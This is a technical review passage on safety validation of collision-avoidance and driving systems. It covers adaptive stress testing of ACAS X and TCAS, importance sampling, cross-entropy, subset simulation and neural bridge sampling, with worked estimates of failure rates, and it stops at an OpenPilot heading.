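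The program also records the best run so far, which often comes from a rollout, because the aim is to find one excellent run rather than a good average. This kind of tree search converges on the optimum with unlimited iterations, but after a few thousand it returns the most likely failure it has found, and a more likely one may exist.

Seeds also have the drawback that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm cannot slightly sharpen a manoeuvre that almost caused a collision. It can only keep the beginning of the run and draw new seeds for the rest.

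### Near misses with ACAS X

For tests with two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew the aircraft's starting positions, speeds and headings from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar recordings of the national airspace. They chose starts that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and kept each start fixed throughout its search. The same model supplied p(x), the probabilities of the pilots' own changes of airspeed, climb rate and turn rate. These changes were the only disturbances, since the simulated sensors had no noise.

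ACAS X issues its first instruction, called an advisory, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, but they took five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds to respond to any later one. Until they responded, they carried on with what they were doing. These delays played a large part in the results, though real pilots may not match this model closely.

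The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found an NMAC in 18. They grouped these by hand, and several depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft passed through the same altitude after the first pilot had received an instruction to climb but before the five-second delay was over. The pilot therefore began climbing from below the other aircraft, towards it. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the next delay left too little time to avoid the NMAC, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

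Other cases involved fast turns, which shorten the time available, or sudden vertical accelerations. In others, a pilot manoeuvred hard against the advisory during the delay, then complied too late. Few of the NMACs had a single cause. In the encounter with the badly timed crossing, for instance, the aircraft were also turning towards each other.

In the other 82 encounters, the best run the search returned contained no NMAC. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether an NMAC was impossible from those starting positions or the search missed one. The 18% is therefore the search's success rate and does not measure how often ACAS X would fail in service.

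For encounters with three aircraft, the team placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre, and ran 1,000 iterations per encounter. They found NMACs in 25 of the 100 encounters. The most important came from the way the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they go round it. But in rare cases all three receive contradictory messages, and ACAS X gives them all the same climb rate to follow, so they converge without gaining any vertical separation. The search found this design weakness without any guidance on where to look, but the ACAS X developers already knew of it, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

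Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with direct Monte Carlo on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. The tree search found more NMACs as the time increased, while direct Monte Carlo found none. This shows that guidance helps, but direct Monte Carlo is an easy baseline to beat. They did not run a falsification tool on the same encounters, so the comparison does not show how much extra computing time it takes to search for likely failures, or how much more likely those failures are than the ones found by a search that ignores probability.

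### Comparing two systems

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS with ACAS X needs to know about encounters that the old system handles safely and the new one does not. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, adapted the method to find them. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with each system, and fed both the same seeds. The reward has five parts:

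- a bonus R if the system under test fails;
- minus its miss distance if it does not;
- minus R if the baseline system fails;
- plus the baseline's miss distance if it does not;
- the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators.

The tree search needs no changes, because it still picks seeds and receives one number in return. The pilots in the two simulators behave identically until the two systems give different advice. After that, the same seed can produce different disturbances in each simulator, so a difference in outcome may be partly due to the pilots' behaviour rather than the systems.

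Lee and colleagues also added a penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about that problem and wanted to find others. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. Each search took three hours on one processor, for a total of 8,100 processor-hours.

Of the 27,000 runs, 28 contained an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and these came from only ten of the starts. In one of these runs, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but they could not level off before the aircraft crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS issued no advisory, and the aircraft passed safely. In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it gave its advice earlier.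 ACAS X tends to wait longer, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

Lee and colleagues then swapped the two systems and found 39 runs, from 22 starts, in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. A typical fault was a series of badly timed reversals. TCAS issued an advisory just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so by the time the pilots responded, they were flying towards each other. TCAS then reversed its advice, and the pilots' delay caused the same problem again. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed three times before the NMAC. ACAS X avoided an NMAC there by advising the pilots slightly earlier and not changing its advice. Lee and colleagues suggest that its better method of estimating the other aircraft's vertical speed may have helped.

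They found it reassuring that the search produced 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, in line with earlier studies that used direct Monte Carlo. The agreement is weak evidence because the number of failures a search returns depends on its settings, and several runs came from the same starts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's direct simulations are a much better guide to the relative risk. In three large sets of encounters, one with 75 million, the probability of NMAC was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. The differential search is more useful for explaining how each system fails.

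Adaptive stress testing can rank runs by likelihood, but it does not give the chance of an accident, because the disturbances are continuous and the reward therefore uses probability densities, multiplied over a run. One encounter in which ACAS X failed had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for another, yet Lee and colleagues judged both to be very rare in operation. This may be partly because the density covers only what happens after the encounter starts. The reward does not penalize an unusual starting position, so the ten starts in 2,700 from which the search found a failure may well be unusual ones. In one case, Lee and colleagues doubted whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

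### What reached the designers

The testers reported their findings to the ACAS X team during development, which helped the team characterise the remaining risk and weigh late alerts against needless ones. Lee and colleagues state that the results contributed to the system's certification case. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. But the published accounts describe no failure that the search revealed first and the designers then fixed. They say the team was aware of two problems, contradictory messages among three aircraft and pilots who manoeuvre against an advisory, but both were already known.

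### From aircraft to pedestrians

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* applied the method to driving. In its pedestrian-crossing tests, the search controls the pedestrians and the car's sensor errors. The car approaches at 25 miles per hour and uses a standard car-following formula, modified so that the car stops for pedestrians in the road but ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into it.

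The main novelty was a second search method, *deep reinforcement learning*. A neural network takes in the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs a probability distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. Training makes disturbances that led to high rewards more likely. Unlike a search over seeds, the network can make small changes to a disturbance. It can also change one pedestrian's movements without changing another's, whereas a single seed controls all of them.

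The table shows how many simulator steps each method used to find collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* reports 100 times the average for one tree search, on the grounds that a tester would need many searches to have confidence in the result. The middle column shows the average without this multiplication.

| Test | Tree search, as reported | Tree search, one run | Deep reinforcement learning |
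|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 4.9 million | 800,000 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million |

The paper concludes that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the steps, which matches the reported results of the first and third tests, but the figure in the second is 43%. Compared with a single tree search, the neural network used about a sixth of the steps in the first test, a sixteenth in the third, and 43 times as many in the second, where the pedestrian only had to keep walking to be hit. Deep reinforcement learning seems to save steps when a collision is harder to bring about.

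The paper also reports that the neural network found collisions that were more likely, but this result depends on how the paper scored likelihood. It used −log(1 + M) instead of the log-probability, where M is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a disturbance departs from its expected value. This formula penalises large disturbances lightly. One disturbance with M = 10 gets a penalty of 2.4, while ten with M = 1 get 6.9 in total. Under the normal distribution that the paper uses as its disturbance model, the log-probability falls with the square of M, so the penalties should be 50 for the single large disturbance and 5 for the ten small ones. The path with the best score is therefore not necessarily the most probable one. The formula also penalises the tree search for the small sensor errors that random seeds produce at every step, even though errors of that size are normal.

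Ranking failures by probability did not remove the unhelpful ones that critics of falsification complain about. In the first and third tests, the pedestrian was to blame for turning or speeding up into the car's path, and the paper accepts that such crashes don't show a designer what to improve. Only the second test exposed a fault in the car, which should have been watching people on the kerb. The paper proposes counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

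### Ships that cross each other's paths

By 2026 researchers had applied adaptive stress testing to commercial trucks and ships. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) tested a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator that combined separate models of the ship's engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts. Different companies may supply these models without revealing their internals, so the search again has to work without seeing the full state. Lee and colleagues had handled this by replaying seeds, while Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues used a neural network with a memory of earlier observations.

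The network controls two other ships. Adversaries that set a ship's acceleration directly at every moment tend to chase the ship under test in ways that no real crew would. Sitorus and colleagues therefore let the network choose only intermediate waypoints, at most five per ship, and limited each change of course to 30 degrees. They trained it on 100 traffic situations so that it would learn a reusable strategy, whereas a tree search starts afresh with every encounter.

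After training, the network with a memory caused the ship under test to collide in 68 of the 100 situations. Two other learning algorithms, which had no memory, caused collisions in 58 and 54. The ship's simple avoidance system was a fairly easy target because it could respond to only one ship at a time, and Sitorus and colleagues knew of this weakness when they designed the test.

Their reward also departs from the original idea. It favours smooth changes of course and headings that would intercept the ship under test, but contains no probabilities estimated from real traffic. The smoothness term keeps the other ships' movements plausible, much as a penalty for breaking traffic laws does in falsification. But without a disturbance model, the method cannot identify which of the 68 collisions is most likely.

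## The case for measuring the failure rate: importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails. The tester draws disturbances from an altered distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failure to correct for the alteration.

### Why a decision needs a number

O'Kelly and colleagues point out that no driving system can avoid every crash. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) says that showing failures exist is trivial in surroundings as varied as city traffic. A search that finds a crash therefore doesn't distinguish a good system from a bad one. Good and bad systems differ in how often they crash, and a decision to deploy depends on that rate.

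In one test, Sinha and colleagues simulated two rockets that had to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind. A rocket with more thrust lands more safely but carries less payload. The standard was at most one failure in 100,000 landings. One design failed 2.3 times in 100,000 and the other 24 times. Engineers could use falsification to find a sequence of gusts that made either rocket fail, but not to learn that one was close to the standard and the other far from it.

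Estimating a probability also makes it less important to assign blame. If a crash happens only when another driver does something absurd, it has a very low probability under p(x) and adds almost nothing to the estimated failure rate. O'Kelly and colleagues prefer this approach to formal rules about fault, which they consider subjective and impossible to complete. The estimate still depends on the accuracy of p(x).

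### Weighting the failures

The failure probability p is the total probability of all the disturbances x that cause a failure. Let F(x) be 1 if x causes a failure and 0 if it does not. Then

p = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx.

Multiplying and dividing by another distribution q(x), the *proposal distribution*, leaves the value unchanged:

p = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the average of F(x) p(x)/q(x) over disturbances drawn from q. The tester therefore draws N disturbances from q, simulates each one, and calculates

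estimate = (1/N) × the sum of F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The weight w is the *likelihood ratio*. If q produces a certain failure a thousand times as often as p does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero for every failure that p(x) can produce, meaning that its average over repetitions of the whole procedure converges to p. If q leaves out some failures, the estimate is too low on average by their combined probability. In practice, the error is nearly the same if q includes a failure mode but almost never samples it.

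Unbiased estimates can still vary widely. The variance is

(1/N) × (average of F(x) w(x)² under q − p²),

and it is zero if every draw is a failure and all the weights are equal. Only one proposal achieves this:

q*(x) = F(x) p(x)/p.

Every weight is then p(x)/q*(x) = p, so a single run gives p exactly. But nobody can use q*, because its formula contains the unknown p and requires knowing in advance which disturbances cause failures. Practical methods try to approximate q* instead.

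The ideal proposal, q*, produces failures in proportion to their ordinary probability, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely failure sequence. In the earlier example, a thousand very improbable sequences lead to one kind of crash and a single likelier sequence leads to another. Adaptive stress testing favors the single sequence, but q* produces the first kind of crash ten times as often as the second. Cohen (2026) derives the same contrast for long sequences of independent disturbances in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*. A proposal for estimating the failure rate should therefore concentrate where most of the failure probability lies, even though one for discovering failures can target the most likely sequence.

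### A worked example

Suppose there is one disturbance, X, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when X is above 4. X could be a sensor error measured in standard deviations. The exact failure probability is p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. For a relative error of 10%, direct Monte Carlo needs

N = (1 − p)/(p × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2 million runs.

Now let q be a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4, so that half of the draws are failures. The weight is

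w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x).

A failure at 4.1 has a weight of 0.00022 and a failure at 5 has a weight of 0.000006. To find the variance, the tester needs the average of F(x) w(x)² under q. One factor of w turns q back into p, and completing the square in the exponent does the rest:

average of F(x) w(x)² = ∫₄^∞ e^(8−4x) p(x) dx = e¹⁶ × P(X > 8) = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹.

Dividing by p², which is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, gives 5.51. The squared relative error is (5.51 − 1)/N, so a relative error of 10% needs N = 4.51/0.01, or about 450 runs. Direct Monte Carlo needs about 7,000 times as many.

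The saving depends on where q is centred. The same calculation for other centres gives:

| Centre of q | Share of draws that fail | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

With q centred on 8, nearly every run fails, yet the estimate is almost as inefficient as direct Monte Carlo. About 99% of the failure probability lies between 4 and 5, but q produces a value in that range only about once in 760 draws. A tester who makes 450 draws has a 55% chance of getting no values in that range. The estimate is then about a hundredth of the true value on average, so the system looks far safer than it is.

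### The cross-entropy method

In a real test, nobody knows where to centre q. The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced, finds a suitable proposal in rounds. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, describe it as a general technique for both optimisation and rare-event simulation. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and a score that shows how close each run came to failure. Each round has four steps:

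1. Draw disturbances from the current q, which is p in the first round, and simulate them.
2. Keep the worst fraction of the runs, often 10%, and note the score that separates them from the rest. If this threshold is already beyond the failure condition, use the failure condition instead.
3. Weight the kept runs by p(x)/q(x), and refit q to them.
4. Repeat with the new q until the threshold reaches the failure condition.

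In the worked example, the score is X itself. With plenty of draws per round and the spread of q fixed at 1, the method goes as follows:

| Round | q centred on | Threshold for the worst 10% | Weighted mean of the kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 (the failure condition) | 4.23 |

The first round needs no failures, since the runs above 1.28 already show which direction to move in. A final set of draws from the normal distribution centred on 4.23 gives the estimate, and again about 450 are enough for 10% error. With a thousand runs per round, the search would take another 3,000 runs.

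The weights in step 3 make the refit pick the member of the family with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from q*, which is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over draws from q*. Without them, each round would be biased towards the points the previous q tended to produce, and the centre would drift too far out.

Minimising this divergence is sensible because it determines roughly how many runs a usable estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, the number is roughly e raised to the power of the divergence. For direct Monte Carlo, this is 1/p, or about 31,600 runs in the example, compared with about 4 for the proposal centred on 4. A relative error of 10% takes roughly a hundred times as many runs in both cases.

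### Why many dimensions cause trouble

The example has one disturbance, but a driving simulation may have hundreds. Suppose there are 100 independent standard normal disturbances and only the first affects whether the system fails. The best proposal shifts the first and leaves the other 99 unchanged. But a refit estimates all 100 means from a limited number of runs, so it also shifts the irrelevant ones slightly by chance. If it averages 25 equally weighted runs, the typical error in each mean is 1/√25 = 0.2.

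An error of δ in the mean of one irrelevant disturbance multiplies the average squared weight by e^(δ²), which is only 1.04 for δ = 0.2. But over 99 such disturbances the combined factor is 52, and the number of runs needed for 10% error rises from 450 to about 29,000. If the refit averages only 11 runs, the typical error in each mean is 0.3 and the number of runs needed rises to 4.1 million, which is more than direct Monte Carlo needs.

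In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of problem for failures beyond a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. They find that the direction of the shift matters most. Unless that direction becomes more accurate as failures become rarer, the divergence from q* grows without limit.

Long runs have the same difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the steps are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight of a run is that of a single step raised to the power of the number of steps. In the left-turn test, if q raises the probability of a major speed-up from 0.001 to 0.1 per step and scales the other probabilities down in proportion, the average squared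 weight is 1.11 for one step, 7.9 for 20 steps and nearly a billion for 200.

Under p, 82% of 200-step runs contain no major speed-up, but under this q fewer than one in a billion are free of them. Each such run has a weight of more than a billion, and almost any practical sample would miss them all. When estimating the failure rate, the error comes from steps that q alters even though they don't affect the crash, such as those long before the car reaches the junction.

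### Recognising a bad estimate

The obvious check is to calculate the variance from the weights in the sample, but a bad estimate can pass it. With q centred on 8 in the worked example, the sample usually misses the runs with large weights, so the calculated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the sample will very probably pass this check within some fixed number of runs, however difficult the problem is. The number in their proof is far more runs than anyone could do (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem shows a flaw in principle but not how often the check misleads people.

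A better check is how evenly the weight is spread. The *effective sample size* is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals N when all the weights are equal. If one of 1,000 runs carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, it is about 4. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual weights and equal ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only if this average is below a limit such as 1%. Either check would normally catch the proposal centred on 8, because a single run usually carries most of the weight.

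Neither check is foolproof. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which all the weights look equal because the sample has missed one very important point. In a safety test, the sample could miss a whole failure mode in the same way.

### Keeping the weights under control

One remedy is to restrict how far q can move from p. O'Kelly and colleagues' highway simulation had about 500 dimensions, of which 404 were parameters of the neural network that drove the other cars. They allowed the mean of each parameter to move by at most 0.01, which kept the likelihood ratios stable and the driving reasonably human-like. But keeping q close to p also limits how common failures can become under q.

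Refitting the variance of q as well as its mean brings q closer to q*, but can make its tail too thin. In the worked example, the failures are bunched just above 4, so the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 4.23 and a variance of only 0.047. Its tail is far thinner than that of p, and a failure at 6 would have a weight of more than a million. Beh and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is infinite whenever the fitted variance is below one half. They also prove that, with this proposal, the number of runs needed for an estimate that is probably close to the true failure rate hardly grows as failures become rarer, though an occasional estimate can still be wildly wrong.

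*Defensive* importance sampling prevents huge weights by mixing ordinary disturbances into the proposal. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x),

where s(x) concentrates on suspected failures. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α) p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the limit is 2. This allowed Dietrich and colleagues to derive an upper confidence bound on the failure probability that holds for any number of runs. In a test of adaptive cruise control, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for direct Monte Carlo.

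For very rare failures, the guarantee requires many runs. At 95% confidence with α = 0.5, one term of the bound is about 17/N regardless of the results. A tester would therefore need at least 1.7 million runs to establish that failures occur less than once in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, 300,000 direct runs without a failure would be enough.

Other methods give q heavier tails than a normal distribution. Heavier tails help when there are few dimensions, but when there are many, they scatter too many draws outside the failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes an algorithm that makes the tails thinner as the number of dimensions grows. This kept the effective sample size high in tests with up to 20 dimensions, far fewer than the 500 in the highway simulation.

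### Splitting a rare event into easier ones

*Subset simulation* avoids likelihood ratios. It defines a series of increasingly rare events, each containing the next and ending with the failure itself, and multiplies their conditional probabilities to estimate the failure's probability. Engineers developed it to estimate how often structures fail, but *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting.

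In the worked example, the chance that X exceeds 1.28 is 0.1. Given that, the chance that it exceeds 2.33 is again 0.1, and the same goes for 3.09 and then 3.72. Given that X exceeds 3.72, the chance that it exceeds 4 is 0.317. Therefore

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

No stage has to estimate a probability below about 0.1. The tester starts with direct Monte Carlo, keeps the worst 10% of runs and sets the first threshold at that cutoff. The algorithm then generates more runs beyond the threshold by making small random changes to the ones kept. It accepts changes with probabilities that keep the runs distributed according to p(x) beyond the threshold, and rejects any that move a run back to the safe side. The worst 10% of the new set define the next threshold, and the process repeats until failures are common.

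*Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) explains that thresholds too far apart recreate the rare-event problem, while thresholds too close together require many stages. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) gives 0.1 as a common choice for the conditional probability.

If the samples at each stage were independent, the example would need about 18,000 runs for 10% error. In practice it would need more, since changed copies of the same survivors resemble each other. A well-placed normal distribution needs only 450 runs, but the tester has to find one that resembles the failures, which this method doesn't require. The number of runs also rises slowly as failures become rarer. For p = 10⁻⁹, the same calculation gives about 66,000 runs, compared with 100 billion for direct Monte Carlo.

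### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues' method, *neural bridge sampling*, also approaches failure in stages but replaces the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. Let f(x) be a safety score, with failure when f(x) is at or below γ. Each stage draws from a distribution proportional to

p(x) × exp(−β × max(0, f(x) − γ)).

When β = 0, the distribution is p(x). As β increases, safe runs become less likely while failures keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the distribution approaches q*. The algorithm chooses each increase in β so that neighbouring distributions still overlap.

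The smooth penalty lets the algorithm use the gradient of f to change the disturbances in ways that make a run less safe, whereas subset simulation changes its survivors at random and checks only whether they remain beyond the threshold.

To calculate p, the algorithm needs the ratio of the total mass of each stage's distribution to that of the previous stage. These ratios serve the same purpose as the conditional probabilities in subset simulation. The algorithm estimates each ratio using a "bridge", a distribution halfway between the two stages that overlaps with both. A neural network also warps the samples from each stage into roughly the shape of a standard normal distribution, which increases the overlap and makes the estimates more accurate.

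In theory, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of log p, whereas for direct Monte Carlo it grows with 1/p. Sinha and colleagues tested the method with 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls per estimate and gave the other methods the same budget. The table gives typical relative errors, which are the square roots of the mean-square errors they reported over ten trials.

| Test | Dimensions | Failure probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
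|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program 1 | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program 2 | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The hill-climbing test shows that the shape of the failure region matters as well as the number of dimensions. Other researchers had formally verified the car's controller, but only for a standing start. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, failures appeared in a thin, irregular region. Multilevel splitting explored this region so poorly that it did worse than direct Monte Carlo. It did well on the 100-dimensional rockets, although neural bridge sampling was more accurate there too.

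The racing programs had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but the first was more than twice as likely to score disastrously low on a randomly generated track. Direct Monte Carlo could not tell them apart at the lowest scores, while neural bridge sampling showed clearly that the second was safer. Its estimates still varied by a third to a half. The racing simulator provided no gradients, so the team had to fit an approximate model of the score to obtain them.

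## Importance sampling of rare traffic scenarios

From 2016 onwards, several groups used importance sampling to test automated vehicles in simulated traffic. Each built a disturbance model p(x), mostly from recordings of human driving, and a proposal q(x) that made the other drivers more dangerous. The systems they tested included a model of a 2011 Volvo's emergency brake and a 2019 version of a driver-assistance program, so the measured failure rates are weak evidence about today's cars. The savings in computing are still relevant, and published estimates range from a factor of 2 to more than 100,000.

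### Cars that cut in

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) uses data from a University of Michigan programme that recorded everyday driving around Ann Arbor. Cameras on 98 of the programme's cars measured the distance to other vehicles and captured 403,581 lane changes in front of the cars. In about 173,600 of these, the vehicle cutting in was slower than the car behind it, so the gap was closing. The team built the distribution p(x) from these cases.

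Three numbers describe each cut-in: the other vehicle's speed, the gap, and the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Small gaps and short times are dangerous, so the team modelled their reciprocals, which puts the dangerous cases in the tail. They fitted a Pareto distribution to 1/gap and an exponential distribution to 1/time. For the proposal, they used exponential distributions with adjustable means, where a larger mean produces more close calls. The other vehicle holds its speed after cutting in, so one draw of the three numbers determines the whole run.

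The system under test combined adaptive cruise control with automatic emergency braking modelled on tests of a Volvo V60. For conflicts, in which the car comes within 30 feet of the other vehicle's rear bumper, the cross-entropy method chose a proposal distribution with shorter gaps and barely changed the times to collision. For crashes, it shortened the times to collision and left the gaps nearly the same, because the emergency brake reacts to the time to collision.

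Zhao and colleagues ran each test until the 80% confidence interval extended no more than 20% either side of the estimate. Direct Monte Carlo meets this standard after about 41 failures. For conflicts, direct Monte Carlo needed 5,900 runs, about 16 times as many as the 364 needed with importance sampling. Yet Zhao and colleagues claim that their method is 2,000 to 20,000 times faster.

The larger figure compares miles driven. In the recordings, a closing cut-in happened once every 7.64 miles, and Zhao and colleagues counted all of those miles for the ordinary test. For the accelerated test, they counted only the distance driven during the cut-ins, about 0.045 miles each. This difference in counting gives a factor of 170, which any simulation that skips the road between cut-ins would gain, even with direct Monte Carlo. Multiplying 170 by 16 gives roughly the 2,770 they report for conflicts.

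Crashes were much rarer, at about one in 150,000 closing cut-ins, and importance sampling itself helped more in estimating their rate. The reported reduction in miles is a factor of 11,700. If each run covered a tenth of a mile, the number of runs would be reduced by a factor of about 150.

The method also worked on data from another country. *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios* (Xu, Zou and Sun, 2018) applied it to 32,104 cut-ins recorded in Shanghai, using the same model of the vehicle. Direct Monte Carlo needed 10,391 runs to estimate the conflict rate, Zhao and colleagues' method needed 435, and a version that chose the proposal distribution with a genetic algorithm needed 286.

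Both direct Monte Carlo and the Michigan method converged to a conflict rate different from the one in the recorded data. The fitted curves did not quite match the recorded gaps and times, and importance sampling carries errors in p(x) into its estimate. Xu and colleagues added a correction factor, calibrated on part of the recorded data, which they say made the result 23% more accurate. The correction is possible for conflicts because the recordings contain enough of them. At the crash rate implied by the Michigan results, 32,104 cut-ins would contain 0.2 crashes on average, too few to calibrate a correction for crashes.

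### A car that brakes ahead

Following another car is harder to test because the leading driver keeps making new decisions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, modelled the leading car from 163,332 recorded episodes of at least 50 seconds. At each step of 0.3 seconds, its next acceleration is

0.034 + 0.85 × current acceleration − 0.0014 × current speed + a random term,

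where the random term has a standard deviation of 0.39 metres per second squared. A run can last 119 steps, so it contains more than a hundred random numbers. The system under test was a simple cruise controller that adjusts its force in proportion to errors in distance and speed.

The team first tried a crude proposal distribution, drawing each random term uniformly from a wide range. The estimated crash rate had not settled after a million runs. Large random terms that point in different directions at successive steps mostly cancel out, so the leading car jittered but remained easy to follow.

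Their second proposal coordinated the steps:

1. For each moment at which a crash could happen, they calculated the most probable sequence of random terms that closes the gap by then.
2. Before each run, they picked one of these moments at random and shifted the mean of every random term by the calculated amount.
3. They weighted each crash by its probability density under p, divided by its average density over all the possible crash moments.

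Like adaptive stress testing, the first step looks for the most likely failure, but it uses exact optimisation instead of trial and error. This is possible because the controller follows known linear equations.

Direct Monte Carlo needed 430 million runs to estimate the crash rate, while the coordinated proposal needed 3,840, a reduction by a factor of 112,000. For conflicts, direct Monte Carlo needed 1.07 million runs and the coordinated proposal needed 3,260, a reduction by a factor of 328. The coordinated proposal needed about the same number of runs in both cases.

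The team actually carried out the 430 million direct runs, and the two estimates agreed. This is unusually good evidence for an importance sampling estimate, and the direct runs were feasible only because the simulation was so simple.

The crashes followed a pattern in which the leading car sped up, the automated car accelerated to catch up and overshot, and the leading car then braked hard. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither the European crash-test programme's protocol nor the ISO standard tests included this sequence.

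### A rendered highway

O'Kelly and colleagues then used a setting closer to real driving, in which a neural network drove from rendered camera images. They reconstructed about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, where their traffic data had been recorded. The imitation-learned models controlled five other vehicles. The search varied all the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as the 404 parameters of those models.

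The team tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar (laser ranging) and one that used the camera. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below a chosen threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. In scenarios drawn from the learned proposal distribution, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The distribution also produced many sideswipes, partly because the team measured time to collision from the centre of the ego vehicle, which gave lower values for side contact than for front or rear impacts.

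Sampling from the proposal distribution generated 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct Monte Carlo. The claimed speed-up over real-world testing, 10 to 300 times per processor, also includes the speed of the simulator, which would benefit direct Monte Carlo equally.

Sampling more dangerous events does not always improve the estimate. For the lidar system, O'Kelly and colleagues compared importance sampling with direct Monte Carlo at 100,000 runs each. Judging by their standard errors, importance sampling reduced the variance by factors of about 2.5, 4.4 and 1.5 at the three strictest thresholds and not at all at the fourth. These figures leave out the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Adding those runs to direct Monte Carlo's 100,000 would have reduced its variance by a factor of six. The camera system needed only 20,000 learning runs because the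 team reused the settings they had found with the lidar system, and they saw similar behaviour with as few as 2,000.

The importance sampling estimates may also be biased downward. In seven of eight comparisons, they were below the best direct estimate. In one of these, for the camera system, the importance sampling estimate was 1.9 in 10,000 and the direct estimate was 4.3 in 10,000, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. This pattern could be chance, because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share the same runs, so the eight comparisons are not independent. But it could also occur if the proposal rarely sampled some kinds of failure.

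### OpenPilot

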